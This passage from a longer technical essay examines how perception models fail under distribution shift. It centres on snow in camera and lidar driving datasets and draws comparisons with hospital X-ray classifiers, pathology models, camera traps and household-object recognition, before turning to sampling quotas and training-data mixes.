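| Cityscapes, clear daytime | 42.0 |
| ACDC, night | 49.6 |
| ACDC, fog | 59.1 |
| ACDC, rain | 63.5 |
| ACDC, snow | 70.5 |

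Training on snow raised the score by 28.5 points, and training on rain raised it by 21.5, three quarters as much, without any snowy images. The rainy and snowy images come from the same country and the same camera, which Sakaridis and colleagues mounted behind the windscreen in both conditions. Wet roads and grey light may also have helped. Only the remaining 7 points clearly required images of snow, so the 28.5-point gain does not by itself show that unfamiliarity is a much larger problem for cameras than Tang and colleagues found for lidar.

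If a company sees a large drop in accuracy in a new city in winter, much of the drop may come from the city or a new camera rather than the snow. Training on recordings made there in rain could remove part of it before the first snowfall.

Another network, HRNet, scored 80.4 on Cityscapes after training there, but only 35.1 on ACDC's snowy images. Training on the 400 snowy training images raised the snow score to 70.2, and training on all 1,600 images, including fog, rain and night, raised it to 76.3. The images of other conditions closed more than half of the gap between 70.2 and 80.4, so lost signal cannot explain all of it. DeepLabv3+'s score in snow, however, fell slightly with the larger set, from 70.5 to 69.6.

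### How much of the image is unreadable

ACDC also marks the pixels that annotators could identify only by using the video or a clear photograph of the same place. Sakaridis and colleagues used these marks to measure the effect of hidden content more directly. They designed a score that rewards a model for reporting low confidence on the marked pixels, then gave DeepLabv3+ a perfect map of them. The map raised the model's score by 1.5 points in snow and 7.9 points at night.

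In these images, darkness made far more of the scene unreadable than snow did. Most errors in snow were in areas that people could still identify. The edge of the road is an exception, because snow can cover both road and pavement. DeepLabv3+ confused the two more often in snow than in any other condition, even after training on snow.

The result depends on which images the team kept, and the team was unlikely to keep a photograph in which nothing was visible. Heavier snow can hide the whole scene. In *Beyond the Camera*, Chowdhury, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested a model that forecasts what a car's camera, thermal camera and lidar will record over the next two seconds. None of their 13 camera clips from heavy snow had enough contrast to show a scene. A camera model would learn almost nothing from extra training images like these, though another sensor might still detect the car ahead.

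In the same study, gains were not proportional to the amount of training data for each condition. Fog made up 23 of the 35 training recordings and clear weather only 5, yet the forecasts were about 3 decibels better than repeating the last camera frame in both conditions. The thermal forecasts were 2 decibels better in light snow, which was absent from training, but not clearly better in fog. The comparison is rough because a repeated frame is a better forecast when little in the scene moves, and the model had already learned from a large amount of other video.

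### From clear American days to Swiss weather

Many developers face a simpler situation than these experiments, with a detector trained on clear days and no snowy data. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, measured how such detectors perform. They trained five camera-based detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them, without further training, on clear BDD100K images and on the four conditions in ACDC. The detectors were three versions of YOLO, a family of fast detectors, plus Faster R-CNN and DETR.

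The score was mean average precision (mAP) over cars, buses, trucks and people. A predicted box counted as correct if it had the right class and its overlap with the true box was more than half of the total area covered by the two boxes. Compared with the clear images, mAP fell by at most 3% in fog, by 19–35% in rain, by 16–24% in snow and by 50–63% at night.

The average for snow hides large differences between classes. The percentages below are the smallest and largest drops among the five detectors:

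| Class | Objects in snowy images | Drop in snow | Objects in night images | Drop at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2,371 | 0–0.5% | 2,000 | 22–34% |
| Person | 778 | 1–11% | 829 | 35–49% |
| Truck | 173 | 24–40% | 22 | 73–91% |
| Bus | 68 | 45–66% | 57 | 77–88% |

The detectors lost almost no accuracy on cars in snow. mAP gives each class the same weight, however many objects it has, so rare classes can dominate the result. For YOLO11m, the detector with the highest score in clear weather, buses and trucks account for 91% of the drop in snow but only 7% of the labelled objects in the snowy images. If each class counted in proportion to its number of objects, the drop would be about 4% instead of 24%.

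Both figures are correct. A missed bus is dangerous even if buses are rare, so a safety team has good reason to give buses the same weight as cars. But a reader who sees only "24% worse in snow" might conclude that the detector misses a quarter more of every kind of object, when it finds cars about as well as before.

### What changed besides the weather

The comparison does not show how much of these losses the weather caused. The clear test images were taken on American roads, and the snowy ones in Switzerland with a different camera. Swiss buses and trucks may also look different, so a detector trained only on American vehicles could miss them even in clear weather.

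The fog images are also Swiss, so they allow a partial check. All five detectors scored higher on buses in fog than on buses in the clear American images. Swiss buses are therefore not always difficult for these detectors, but the fog images contain only 23 buses.

The snow images also contain only 68 buses, of which YOLOv8m, another of the detectors, found 22. If each bus were a separate case, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would be 22–44%, below the 55% it found in clear American images. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drop. But ACDC images from one drive can be as little as 20 seconds or 50 metres apart, so the same bus may appear in several photographs, in which case the interval is too narrow.

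The clear test images also show denser traffic, with about 11 labelled cars each, compared with fewer than five in the snowy ones. Cars in dense traffic often hide one another, so the snowy images may be easier. Simpler traffic could then offset a real loss from snow, which might explain why cars show no drop here although the lidar detector of Tang and colleagues lost 9 points on them. Mahin and colleagues also record any improvement as a drop of zero, which adds to the problem.

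A better baseline would be labelled clear-weather images from the same Swiss routes, taken with the same camera. The difference in accuracy between clear American and clear Swiss images would then measure the effect of place and camera, and the difference between clear and snowy Swiss images would measure the effect of weather.

The drop at night is easier to trust because it is large even for cars and people, which have hundreds or thousands of examples. But it doesn't show that more night data would solve the problem. In the BDD100K comparison by Yu and colleagues, training on non-daytime images recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost at those hours. Darkness seems to remove much of the information a camera needs.

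### Which detector loses least

Faster R-CNN had the smallest drop in snow, at 16%, but YOLO11m still scored higher there. Faster R-CNN fell from 55.9 on clear images to 47.0 on snowy ones, while YOLO11m fell 24%, from 68.2 to 51.6. The order of the five detectors barely changed between clear and snowy images, which fits Miller and colleagues' finding that scores in old and new conditions usually rise together.

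Small differences between the detectors' scores may not reflect their designs. Mahin and colleagues trained each detector with a single random seed, and D'Amour and colleagues showed that changing the seed can alter how a model behaves in new conditions. All five detectors used the same learning rate, which may suit some designs better than others; DETR scored only 28.0 even on clear images.

Mahin and colleagues also checked calibration, meaning how well a detector's confidence matches the share of its detections that are correct. If a well-calibrated detector gives 80% confidence to 100 boxes, about 80 of them should be right. They sorted detections by confidence and calculated the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For the three YOLO detectors, the gap was about 2 percentage points both in clear weather and in snow. For Faster R-CNN, it grew from 20 to 24 points in snow, and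 for DETR, from 44 to 54.

The YOLO result is encouraging for software that uses confidence to decide when to slow down, but the check covers only the boxes that a detector produces. A bus that the detector misses completely has no box or confidence value and doesn't affect the result, so a detector can be well calibrated even if it misses most buses.

### Changing one factor at a time in a simulator

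Real recordings usually differ in several respects at once, but in a simulator researchers can choose the conditions for each test. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) uses the VISTA simulator, which turns recordings of real drives into scenes that a simulated car can move through. It describes each environment by five factors: rural or urban scene, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users are cars or animals.

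The tests covered driving policies, which are programs that turn camera images into driving commands. Each command changes the car's position and therefore the next image, so small steering errors can build up, which a test on still images would miss. Each test had 100 drives of up to 200 steps. A drive succeeded if the car completed all 200 steps, and events such as leaving the road ended it early.

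Most of the policies were trained on rural roads on dry summer days. On average, success fell by 31% in urban scenes, 31% at night, 15% in spring, 10% in autumn, 10% when animals replaced cars, and 7% in rain.

The simulator had no separate test for snow because snow appeared only in winter. Changing from summer to winter, from dry roads to snow and from cars to animals all at once lowered performance by about 24.5% on average. That is less than the average drop from changing to a city or to darkness alone.

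These averages are not all comparable, because different policies were tested differently. All the rainy test scenes were urban, for example, so rain could be the only change from training conditions only for a policy trained on urban roads. Such a policy may have been better prepared in general, so the 7% drop for rain is not directly comparable to the 31% drop for night.

### Why the losses do not add up

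A team can't reliably predict the combined loss from several factors by measuring each one separately and adding the results. Mallak and Maalouf measured an average drop of 29% when moving to an urban scene and to night together, less than for either change alone. Adding the two separate losses would have predicted about 62%. They suggest that street lighting in cities may make edges visible again at night.

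Other combinations were much worse than expected. Changing from spring to summer and from day to night together reduced performance by 81%. But that figure comes from policies trained in spring, which did poorly in most tests, while the 31% drop for night alone is an average that includes other policies. The gap may partly reflect the weaker spring-trained policies.

The results of a single policy avoid this problem. The one below used features from BLIP-2, a large model pretrained on images and text, and learned to drive only on rural roads on dry summer days:

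| Test environment | Factors changed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Rural, summer, dry, day | 0 | 100% |
| Rural, summer, dry, night | 1 | 92.1% |
| Rural, winter, snow, day | 2 | 99.1% |
| Urban, summer, dry, day | 1 | 60.6% |
| Urban, summer, dry, night | 2 | 84.8% |
| Urban, summer, rain, day | 2 | 80.7% |

In the urban scene, success was 24 points higher in darkness and 20 points higher in rain than in dry daylight. Street lights could explain the improvement at night, but there is no obvious reason rain would make city driving easier. More likely, the recordings behind these scenes come from different streets, and the dry daytime route was the hardest. If so, the simulator's scores don't isolate the effects of weather and light. The high score in snow may also be due to an easy rural road.

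### Summer or winter training data

Mallak and Maalouf also compared three policies with the same design and amount of training data, each trained in a different season. These policies learned directly from the images, without pretrained features. Their average success rate across all new environments was 52.4% after training in summer, 50.9% after winter snow and 45.4% after spring.

When only one factor changed, the policy trained in winter succeeded in 98% of drives, compared with 77% for spring and 65% for summer. Mallak and Maalouf take this as evidence that winter training prepares a policy best for single changes, but their tests do not support that conclusion well. Only one of the 16 environments in their BLIP-2 results differs from winter snow by a single factor, and that change, from cars to animals, is one of the mildest. The single changes for the policy trained in summer included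 night and urban scenes.

With three changes, the winter policy succeeded in 40% of drives and the summer policy in 36%, but again the tests differed. The overall averages are also weighted towards summer, because 10 of the 16 environments are summer scenes. The choice of test conditions is also a form of selection, because a test set with more winter roads could reverse the order of two policies that are only 1.5 points apart.

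More data explains only part of the 11.8-point gain that Mallak and Maalouf report when the number of training drives rose from 5 to 14, because the 5 drives took place in spring and the 14 in summer. When both sets came from summer, success rose from 52.4% to 57.2%, a gain of 4.8 points.

### A policy that learned to drive only in summer

The BLIP-2 policy, trained without any snowy driving data, completed 99.1% of its drives in winter snow. This is the clearest case in these experiments of a model handling unseen winter conditions. It also shows that snow in these scenes did not hide the visual information needed to keep the car on the road.

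In the driving experiment, a small network learned to turn BLIP-2's features for each part of the image into driving commands, while BLIP-2 stayed unchanged. Averaged over all 15 new environments, this system succeeded in 88.5% of drives, compared with 57.2% for a network of the same kind that learned from the images alone. With features from two other pretrained models, CLIP and DINO, the success rates were 86.4% and 84.0%.

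The policy's driving data contained no snow, but the system also includes BLIP-2, which was probably trained on images of snow. Its pretraining used a very large collection of images that almost certainly includes winter roads.

Extra driving data did not always help in snow. Adding night drives to the summer data left the policy's success rate in snow at 99.4%. Adding urban drives as well reduced it to 94.1%, but improved the policy's performance in several urban environments.

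The policy took about 2.4 seconds per decision with BLIP-2, which is about 70 times too slow to drive a real car at the simulator's rate of 30 images per second. A car at 54 km/h travels 36 metres in 2.4 seconds. DINO took about 40 milliseconds per decision, which is still slightly too slow for 30 decisions per second.

### What a seven-second drive leaves out

At 30 steps per second, each of these simulated drives lasted less than seven seconds. That is long enough to test whether a policy follows the road, but a drive may end before the car has to brake for a pedestrian or turn at an icy junction. Mallak and Maalouf's five factors also cover what is on and around the road, but not how well the tyres grip it. A success rate of 99.1% in snow therefore does not show whether the car could have stopped.

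Grip can change the outcome even if the car recognises everything correctly. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) gives a friction coefficient of 0.70–0.80 for dry asphalt and 0.1–0.6 for a wet or icy surface. It calculates stopping distance as the braking distance plus the distance the car covers during the reaction time. At 48 km/h (30 mph) with a reaction time of one second, the car needs about 26 metres on dry asphalt with a coefficient of 0.75. It needs 51 metres with a coefficient of 0.25, and 107 metres with 0.1, the lowest value in the paper's range. Braking at 0.1 would take almost 14 seconds, twice as long as an entire drive in the simulator.

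Longer stopping distances on slippery roads also make the detector's task harder. Vassilev and colleagues tested whether a group of detectors recognised a stop sign with an average confidence of at least 75% before the car was too close to stop. They used the stopping distance for a dry road, about 26 metres, in every simulated weather condition, and found that detection became less reliable as the distance to the sign grew. On a road with a friction coefficient of 0.25, the detectors would have to recognise the same sign from about twice as far away. Recognising it at 30 metres, which is early enough on a dry road, would then be too late even if snow had not reduced the detector's accuracy.

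## The same failure across hospitals, countries and cameras

Snowy scenes in a driving dataset often also differ from the other scenes in city, camera and number of pedestrians. Some of these changes are easier to separate in other fields. X-ray archives come with known disease rates, wildlife cameras stay in one place for months, and photographs of household objects show how much objects with the same name can vary in appearance.

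### A pneumonia detector in three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 112,120 chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in Maryland, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. None of the three collections is a random sample of patients. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff bring to patients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients.

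The labels differed too. At Mount Sinai, a program read the radiologists' reports and counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist only mentioned it as a possibility. 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

The score in the table is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

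| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Both pooled | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each model trained at a single hospital did worse at the other large hospital than at its own. Training on images from both hospitals barely changed the score within either one, but the score on the pooled images jumped to 0.931.

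The pooled test rewards a model for recognising the hospital. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in it come from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other images come from NIH. Suppose a model gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low one. With ties counting half, its AUC is the average of those two shares:

AUC = (0.92 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.86

Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861 for such a model, which never looks at the lungs.

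A separate network identified the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Within Mount Sinai, another network distinguished emergency-department images from ward images without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, against 32.8% in the emergency department). A network trained and tested in a single hospital could therefore still use the same shortcut, predicting pneumonia partly from where the image was taken.

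The fall in AUC from 0.931 at the training hospitals to 0.815 in Indiana, often used to summarise the study, overstates how much worse the model performed at a new hospital. Much of the fall arises because pooling the training hospitals' images inflated the first score. When tested on each of those hospitals separately, the same model scored only 0.733 and 0.805. The Indiana images also include only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the true AUC there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885.

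### Changing the disease rates on purpose

A second experiment gives better evidence that the shortcut does harm. Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each large hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of the patients in every set, but the researchers varied how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC, both pooled | AUC, Indiana |
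|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as at home. Every unequal split raised the score at home and lowered it in Indiana. A team that looked only at the pooled score would have picked the model that did worst in Indiana. Each figure is uncertain because there were few Indiana cases, but the scores moved in the same direction for all four unequal splits, and the amount of data and the overall disease rate stayed fixed.

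### When the ranking transfers but the threshold does not

A difference in disease rates can make a model's predicted probabilities wrong at a new hospital, even if the model ignores which hospital an image came from. Suppose pneumonia looks the same at Mount Sinai and NIH and only its frequency differs. The odds of pneumonia are 0.342/0.658 ≈ 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012/0.988 ≈ 0.012 at NIH, about 43 times lower. An image that indicates a 50% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai would therefore indicate about a 2% chance at NIH. Looser labelling at Mount Sinai explains some of the gap, so the correction for real patients would be smaller.

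In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH images and tested them on images from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. With the same threshold, one network caught 42.4% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but only one of the 121 cases at Stanford. A change in the frequency of edema alone would not have caused this drop, because the sick patients' images would have looked the same and the network would have caught the same share of them.

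The network still ranked Stanford patients with edema above those without it most of the time (AUC above 0.82). The Stanford images evidently received lower scores whether or not the patient had edema. One possible reason is that far more of them were taken from the front, as is usual for patients who cannot stand. The labels also differed, since panels of radiologists labelled the Stanford images, while software extracted the NIH labels from reports.

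Only this network's ranking of images transferred to the other hospitals. Averaged over the findings that the hospitals' labels shared, its AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford, and in Hanoi it rose from 0.829 to 0.893. Chapagai and colleagues think cleaner labels explain the rise. A hospital in this position may need a few hundred labelled local images to reset the threshold, which is much less work than training a new model.

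A doctor would not easily notice the failure from a heatmap of the image regions that influenced the network. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly such maps concentrated on the chest, and tested whether this helped to identify wrong results. Adding this measure to the network's confidence never raised the AUC for detecting errors by more than 0.011. In Hanoi it made error detection worse for one network, because the map pattern associated with errors at NIH was associated with correct results in Hanoi. Explanations seemed to help people distrust a bad model in the wolf and husky experiment, where the shortcut was snow that anyone could see.

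A higher score at an outside hospital can also reflect the choice of test cases. In the *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), every competing method scored higher on NIH images than on images from the Spanish collection that served as the internal test. The NIH set had only 79 images, chosen non-randomly, and 28 of them showed scoliosis. Average precision rises with the share of positive cases, so random guessing would score about 35 out of 100 for scoliosis. The organisers warn against reading the result as proof that models now transfer between hospitals.

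Rafferty and Rajan (2025) report less favourable results in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*. They trained seven types of network on each of four large public collections and tested them on the others. Performance dropped substantially, most of all on measures that depend on how common a disease is, so differing disease rates may account for part of the drop. They also trained a network to identify the collection an image came from, and it was right almost every time. Zech and colleagues had also found, seven years earlier, that the hospital was easy to recognise.

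### Tissue slides with a hospital signature

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue that a laboratory has stained and scanned. Pathology foundation models are large networks pretrained on huge numbers of these images. They turn each small patch of a slide into a list of numbers, and developers train simple classifiers on those numbers. Since many developers reuse the same few models, any information in the numbers about which hospital a slide came from carries over into many products.

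de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models on 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. From the output of one model, Phikon-v2, a simple classifier named the centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83%.

They also looked at the 50 patches whose numbers were most similar to those of each patch, and calculated

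R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

A value above 1 means that cancer type affects the numbers more than the centre does. Of the ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

A model can encode which hospital a patch came from without using that information to make a diagnosis, so de Jong and colleagues examined the errors of a classifier that copies the most common label among a patch's neighbours. They did this only for breast and colon cancer, for which they had slides from all five hospitals. If the hospital had no influence, one in five of the neighbours behind a wrong answer would come from the same hospital as the patch. In Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest such neighbours did.

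A larger study tested 20 models on slides from 34 centres with a benchmark called PathoROB. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute whose researchers led the work, a classifier could identify the hospital from the models' outputs with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a system classified a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue in the training data. The system used the same kind of shortcut as the pneumonia classifier, but it was built on top of a much larger model.

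More training data helps somewhat. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.69 between training data size and robustness across the 20 models, but none was fully robust. Scores on PathoROB's version of the index, which cannot exceed 1, ranged from 0.463 to 0.877.

Further training can remove much of the signature. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) raised the average PathoROB score of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87, and the models also did better overall on medical tasks. The researchers tested their own method and work for Waiv, a company that develops such models, so an outside replication would be valuable.

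Their most informative test used slides from five Dutch centres that were absent from the extra training. Before that training, a program that sorted Phikon-v2's outputs by similarity grouped them by centre, with no relation to whether the tissue contained cancer. After it, the groups followed the presence of cancer instead of the centre. Slides from three centres that had used the same model of scanner originally formed a single cloud. Much of the apparent difference between hospitals may therefore come from their scanners, just as some of the apparent effect of snow on cameras in Switzerland probably came from the change of camera.

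*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* examined soft-tissue tumours and also found that scanners were a dominant cause of errors. Even the best models lost 6–10% accuracy on slides stained at several institutions. Adding a small number of outside slides to the classifier's training data recovered much of the lost accuracy.

### Cameras that never move

A camera trap takes pictures when heat or movement triggers it. Nobody chooses the moment or frames the animal, which removes one source of selection, but someone still decides where to put the camera. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) uses 57,868 images from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. Models were trained on images from ten locations, then tested on images taken at those locations on other days and on images from nine new locations. All the cameras were in one region, so the species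 were largely the same across locations.

A classifier given the whole image misclassified 19.1% of animal images from the old locations and 41.0% from the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in both groups, so differences in species frequency probably do not explain the increase in errors.

The background explains some of the gap. When Beery and colleagues trained on only the rectangle around each animal, the error was 8.1% at old locations and 19.6% at new ones. Removing the surrounding scenery roughly halved the gap, from 22 points to 11, but the error was still more than twice as high at new locations. The rest of the gap may come from lighting, camera angle, the type of flash or the background left in the rectangle.

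More pictures from the same cameras improved accuracy at new locations only slightly. In a separate run with cropped images, it was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Increasing the number of cameras from two to ten did not help much either. Beery and colleagues expect that using far more than ten would narrow the gap, but their experiment could not test this.

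The experiment also shows that seasonal change can affect performance even when the camera stays in one place. Beery and colleagues first considered training on images from before a certain date and testing on later ones, but found that changing vegetation and animal populations made the task harder. They trained on even days and tested on odd days instead. This isolates the effect of location, but leakage between neighbouring days inflates the score at the training locations. A biologist who trains a model in summer and uses it at a new site in winter should expect a larger drop in performance than these figures suggest.

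The WILDS benchmark (2021), a set of tests for distribution shift, includes a camera-trap task of the same kind, with test images from cameras that were not used in training. Other tests also change the region. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) includes species that are absent from the training region, so some of the answers are outside the training support. An ordinary classifier cannot name an animal for which it has no label, even if the picture is clear.

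*WildIng* (2026) proposes a model meant to transfer between continents and evaluates it on the 2018 images and on a collection from the Serengeti. Its version of the Serengeti data contains only pictures of single animals that a detector had found with more than 70% confidence. Herds and half-hidden animals are therefore missing or scarce, so a score on these images is weak evidence of how well the model would recognize them.

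### Finding an animal is easier than naming it

The camera-trap study also contains a case of successful transfer. Beery and colleagues trained detectors to draw boxes around animals of any species. On single images, the better detector scored 77.6 mAP at old locations and 71.4 at new ones. But a camera usually takes a short burst of pictures, and when the researchers used the detector's most confident box from each burst, the scores rose to 86.2 and 85.4, a gap of only 0.8 points.

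It probably helped that the detectors had already learned from a broad collection of everyday photographs, and that an animal's shape against its surroundings varies less than the details that separate a bobcat from a house cat. Bursts probably helped too, because one badly lit frame matters less when the detector has several chances.

Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, turned this into a practical method. A general detector finds the animals in a new region, and biologists label a small number of the results to train a local species classifier. The paper includes example pictures of the detector finding animals in regions and of species absent from its training data, but these are weaker evidence than scores would be.

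Something similar may hold on winter roads. In the tests on Swiss images, detectors trained on American images from clear days still found cars in snow but missed many buses and trucks. A system that only had to detect a large object in its path, without classifying it, might lose less accuracy. It would still need testing in snow, where a drift can look like a large object.

### Soap, spices and beds

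A sharp, well-lit photograph can still differ from a model's training data. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested six recognition systems, five of them commercial, on Dollar Street, a collection for which photographers visited 264 homes in 54 countries and recorded each family's income. A system was counted as correct if any of its top five predictions matched the object.

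Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500. It was about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. All six systems were less accurate for lower-income homes.

The commercial systems labelled a photograph of soap in a Nepalese home as food, such as cheese or bread. For a soap dispenser in a British bathroom, several systems at least recognised the sink or the bathroom. DeVries and colleagues suggest that such errors occur because the objects look different and because they appear in different surroundings, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom. A system that partly relies on a sink to recognise soap is using a shortcut, but the researchers inferred this reliance from examples and did not test it by changing the background.

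The way the training collections were built favoured rich countries, even if nobody intended it. Their creators typically started with a list of English words and searched websites such as Flickr for matching pictures. These searches find few photographs tagged in Hindi, and an English search for "wedding" returns different scenes from a Hindi one. Maps of three popular collections show few images from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to their populations.

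The test has limits. The score for any single country is uncertain because Dollar Street averages about five homes per country, and photographs from one home share the same rooms and light. All the people who judged the answers lived in the United States. Some labels describe what an object is for. For example, pots used to keep food cool can be labelled "refrigerator", so a system that correctly answers "pot" may get no credit.

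*Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) addresses the labelling problem by adding the ordinary name of the object and a description of its function to each picture. A straw mat labelled "bed" gets the name "straw mat" and the description "object used for sleeping". Researchers can then distinguish a system that fails to recognise the mat from one that recognises it but does not know that people sleep on it. For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators compared 14,000 Dollar Street pictures with typical examples of the same object and noted differences in pose, size, style and how much of the object was hidden. These notes let researchers check whether errors come from the objects or from the way people photographed them.

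More balanced image collections would help models recognize unfamiliar kinds of soap, but DeVries and colleagues doubt that balancing can solve the whole problem, because some objects will always have few pictures. They think models will also have to learn new kinds of object from a few examples.

### Which of these cases resembles snow

Each of these failures has a counterpart on winter roads:

| Case | What changes at the new source | Counterpart in winter driving |
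|---|---|---|
| Soap in Nepal | The object is visible but looks unfamiliar | A pedestrian in a thick coat against a white background |
| Pneumonia at NIH and Mount Sinai | How often each answer is right | Fewer cyclists in January |
| Models trained on pooled hospitals | The source no longer predicts the answer | Snow recorded only where nobody walks |
| A straw mat labelled "bed" | The right answer for a similar image | Stopping distance on ice that looks like wet asphalt |
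| A blurred animal at night | The image contains less information | Snowfall that hides the car ahead |

Camera images of moderate snow are probably most like the soap example, since people could still identify most of what the models got wrong in the snowy Swiss images. Images of heavy snowfall are more like the blurred animal.

The pooled hospitals matter most for a company trying to fix its winter problem, because adding snowy images can create the same shortcut. As an invented example, suppose the company has 50,000 summer images from city streets, 40% of them with a pedestrian, and buys 50,000 snowy images from a rural highway, 1% of them with a pedestrian. A model that ranked every dry road above every snowy one, without looking for people, would have an AUC of 0.80 for detecting pedestrians on the pooled images. A network trained on this mixture could learn that people are unlikely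 wherever the road is white, which would make it more likely to miss pedestrians in a snowy city centre.

Scoring each source separately would expose the problem, as it did for the hospitals, as long as the snowy test images include enough pedestrians. The 500 in this example may all come from a few villages along the highway. This risk is lower for the paired recordings from Waterloo, because the same car drove similar streets in both kinds of weather.

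## Collecting or simulating the missing conditions

Adding snowy images from a highway where nobody walks gives a dataset examples of snow but none of pedestrians in snow. A team can avoid this by planning before it collects any images. It lists the conditions where the detector will be used, sets a quota of images for each, and records each image's probability of being selected.

### Quotas with known chances

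The list has to combine conditions, because a camera image of snow at night looks very different from one of snow at noon. Suppose a team distinguishes five road surfaces (dry, wet, slushy, snow-packed and icy), three levels of snowfall, three levels of light and three kinds of surroundings. That makes 135 combinations, so 10,000 labels spread evenly over them come to about 74 each. The team can merge combinations that rarely occur, such as heavy snowfall on a dry road. Each combination also needs images with and without pedestrians, or the model could learn to use the weather to predict whether a pedestrian is present.

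Quotas are easy to meet in a simulator. Sun, Segu and colleagues generated more than 4,800 driving sequences for *SHIFT*. Across the sequences with fixed conditions, they distributed combinations of weather, time of day and traffic density evenly. But quotas cover only the conditions that designers include, and the weather options in *SHIFT* are cloud, rain and fog, so the dataset contains no snow.

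Equal quotas distort the frequencies, which is why the team has to record the chances of selection. Suppose a fleet records a million images, 100,000 of them with snow, and the team draws a test set of 5,000 snowy and 5,000 clear ones at random. Each snowy image had a 1 in 20 chance of selection and each clear one a 1 in 180 chance, so they stand for 20 and 180 recorded images. If a detector is wrong on 30% of the snowy images and 5% of the clear ones, its plain average error is 17.5%, but its error on the fleet's images is

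(5,000 × 20 × 0.30 + 5,000 × 180 × 0.05) / 1,000,000 = 7.5%

The quota barely reduces overall precision. The typical error of the 7.5% estimate is 0.28 percentage points, compared with 0.26 for a simple random sample of 10,000. For snow alone, the typical error falls from about 1.4 points to 0.6.

### What 10,000 extra labels can buy

The detector in the running example was trained on 99,900 clear images and 100 snowy ones. It is wrong on 5% of clear images and half of the snowy ones. Suppose the company can pay for 10,000 more labels. If it picks images at random from the old source, about ten will show snow.

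To estimate what each choice would achieve, we assume that 20 points of the error in snow come from lost signal and would remain even with more data. We assume the other 30 points shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of snowy training images. The error on clear images stays at 5%.

| How the company picks the 10,000 images | New snowy images | Error in snow | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
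| No new images | 0 | 50% | 9.5% |
| At random from the old source | about 10 | 48.6% | 9.4% |
| At random from images met in use | about 1,000 | 29.0% | 7.4% |
| Quota of half snow | 5,000 | 24.2% | 6.9% |
| Only snow | 10,000 | 23.0% | 6.8% |

Under the same rule, 10,000 extra clear images would lower the error in use by at most another 0.2 points. Nearly all the benefit comes from the first few thousand snowy images. The second 5,000 lower the error in use by only 0.1 points, so the company would probably do better to spend that money on images of other kinds of snow.

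The 1/√n rule is an assumption with some empirical support. In *Representation Matters* (2021), Rolf, Worledge and colleagues fitted curves of this type to five datasets. On one dataset, of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the error in each group fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples from that group, and examples from the other group hardly affected it. On three other datasets, including one of book reviews, the total number of examples mattered more, so the rule doesn't hold everywhere.

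### Why the training mix can differ from the roads

It might seem that a detector meant for roads with 10% snow should learn from 10% snow. Rolf and colleagues show why a rare condition usually deserves more. Let γ be a condition's share of the cases in use and α its share of the training data. Suppose its error shrinks as σ²/(αN)^p, where N is the total number of training examples, σ² measures how much error more data could remove, and p how quickly it does so. At the best mix, one more example lowers the overall error by the same amount whichever condition it comes from. That amount is proportional to γσ²/α^(p+1), so the best share is

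α = (γσ²)^(1/(p+1)) / (sum of the same term over all conditions)

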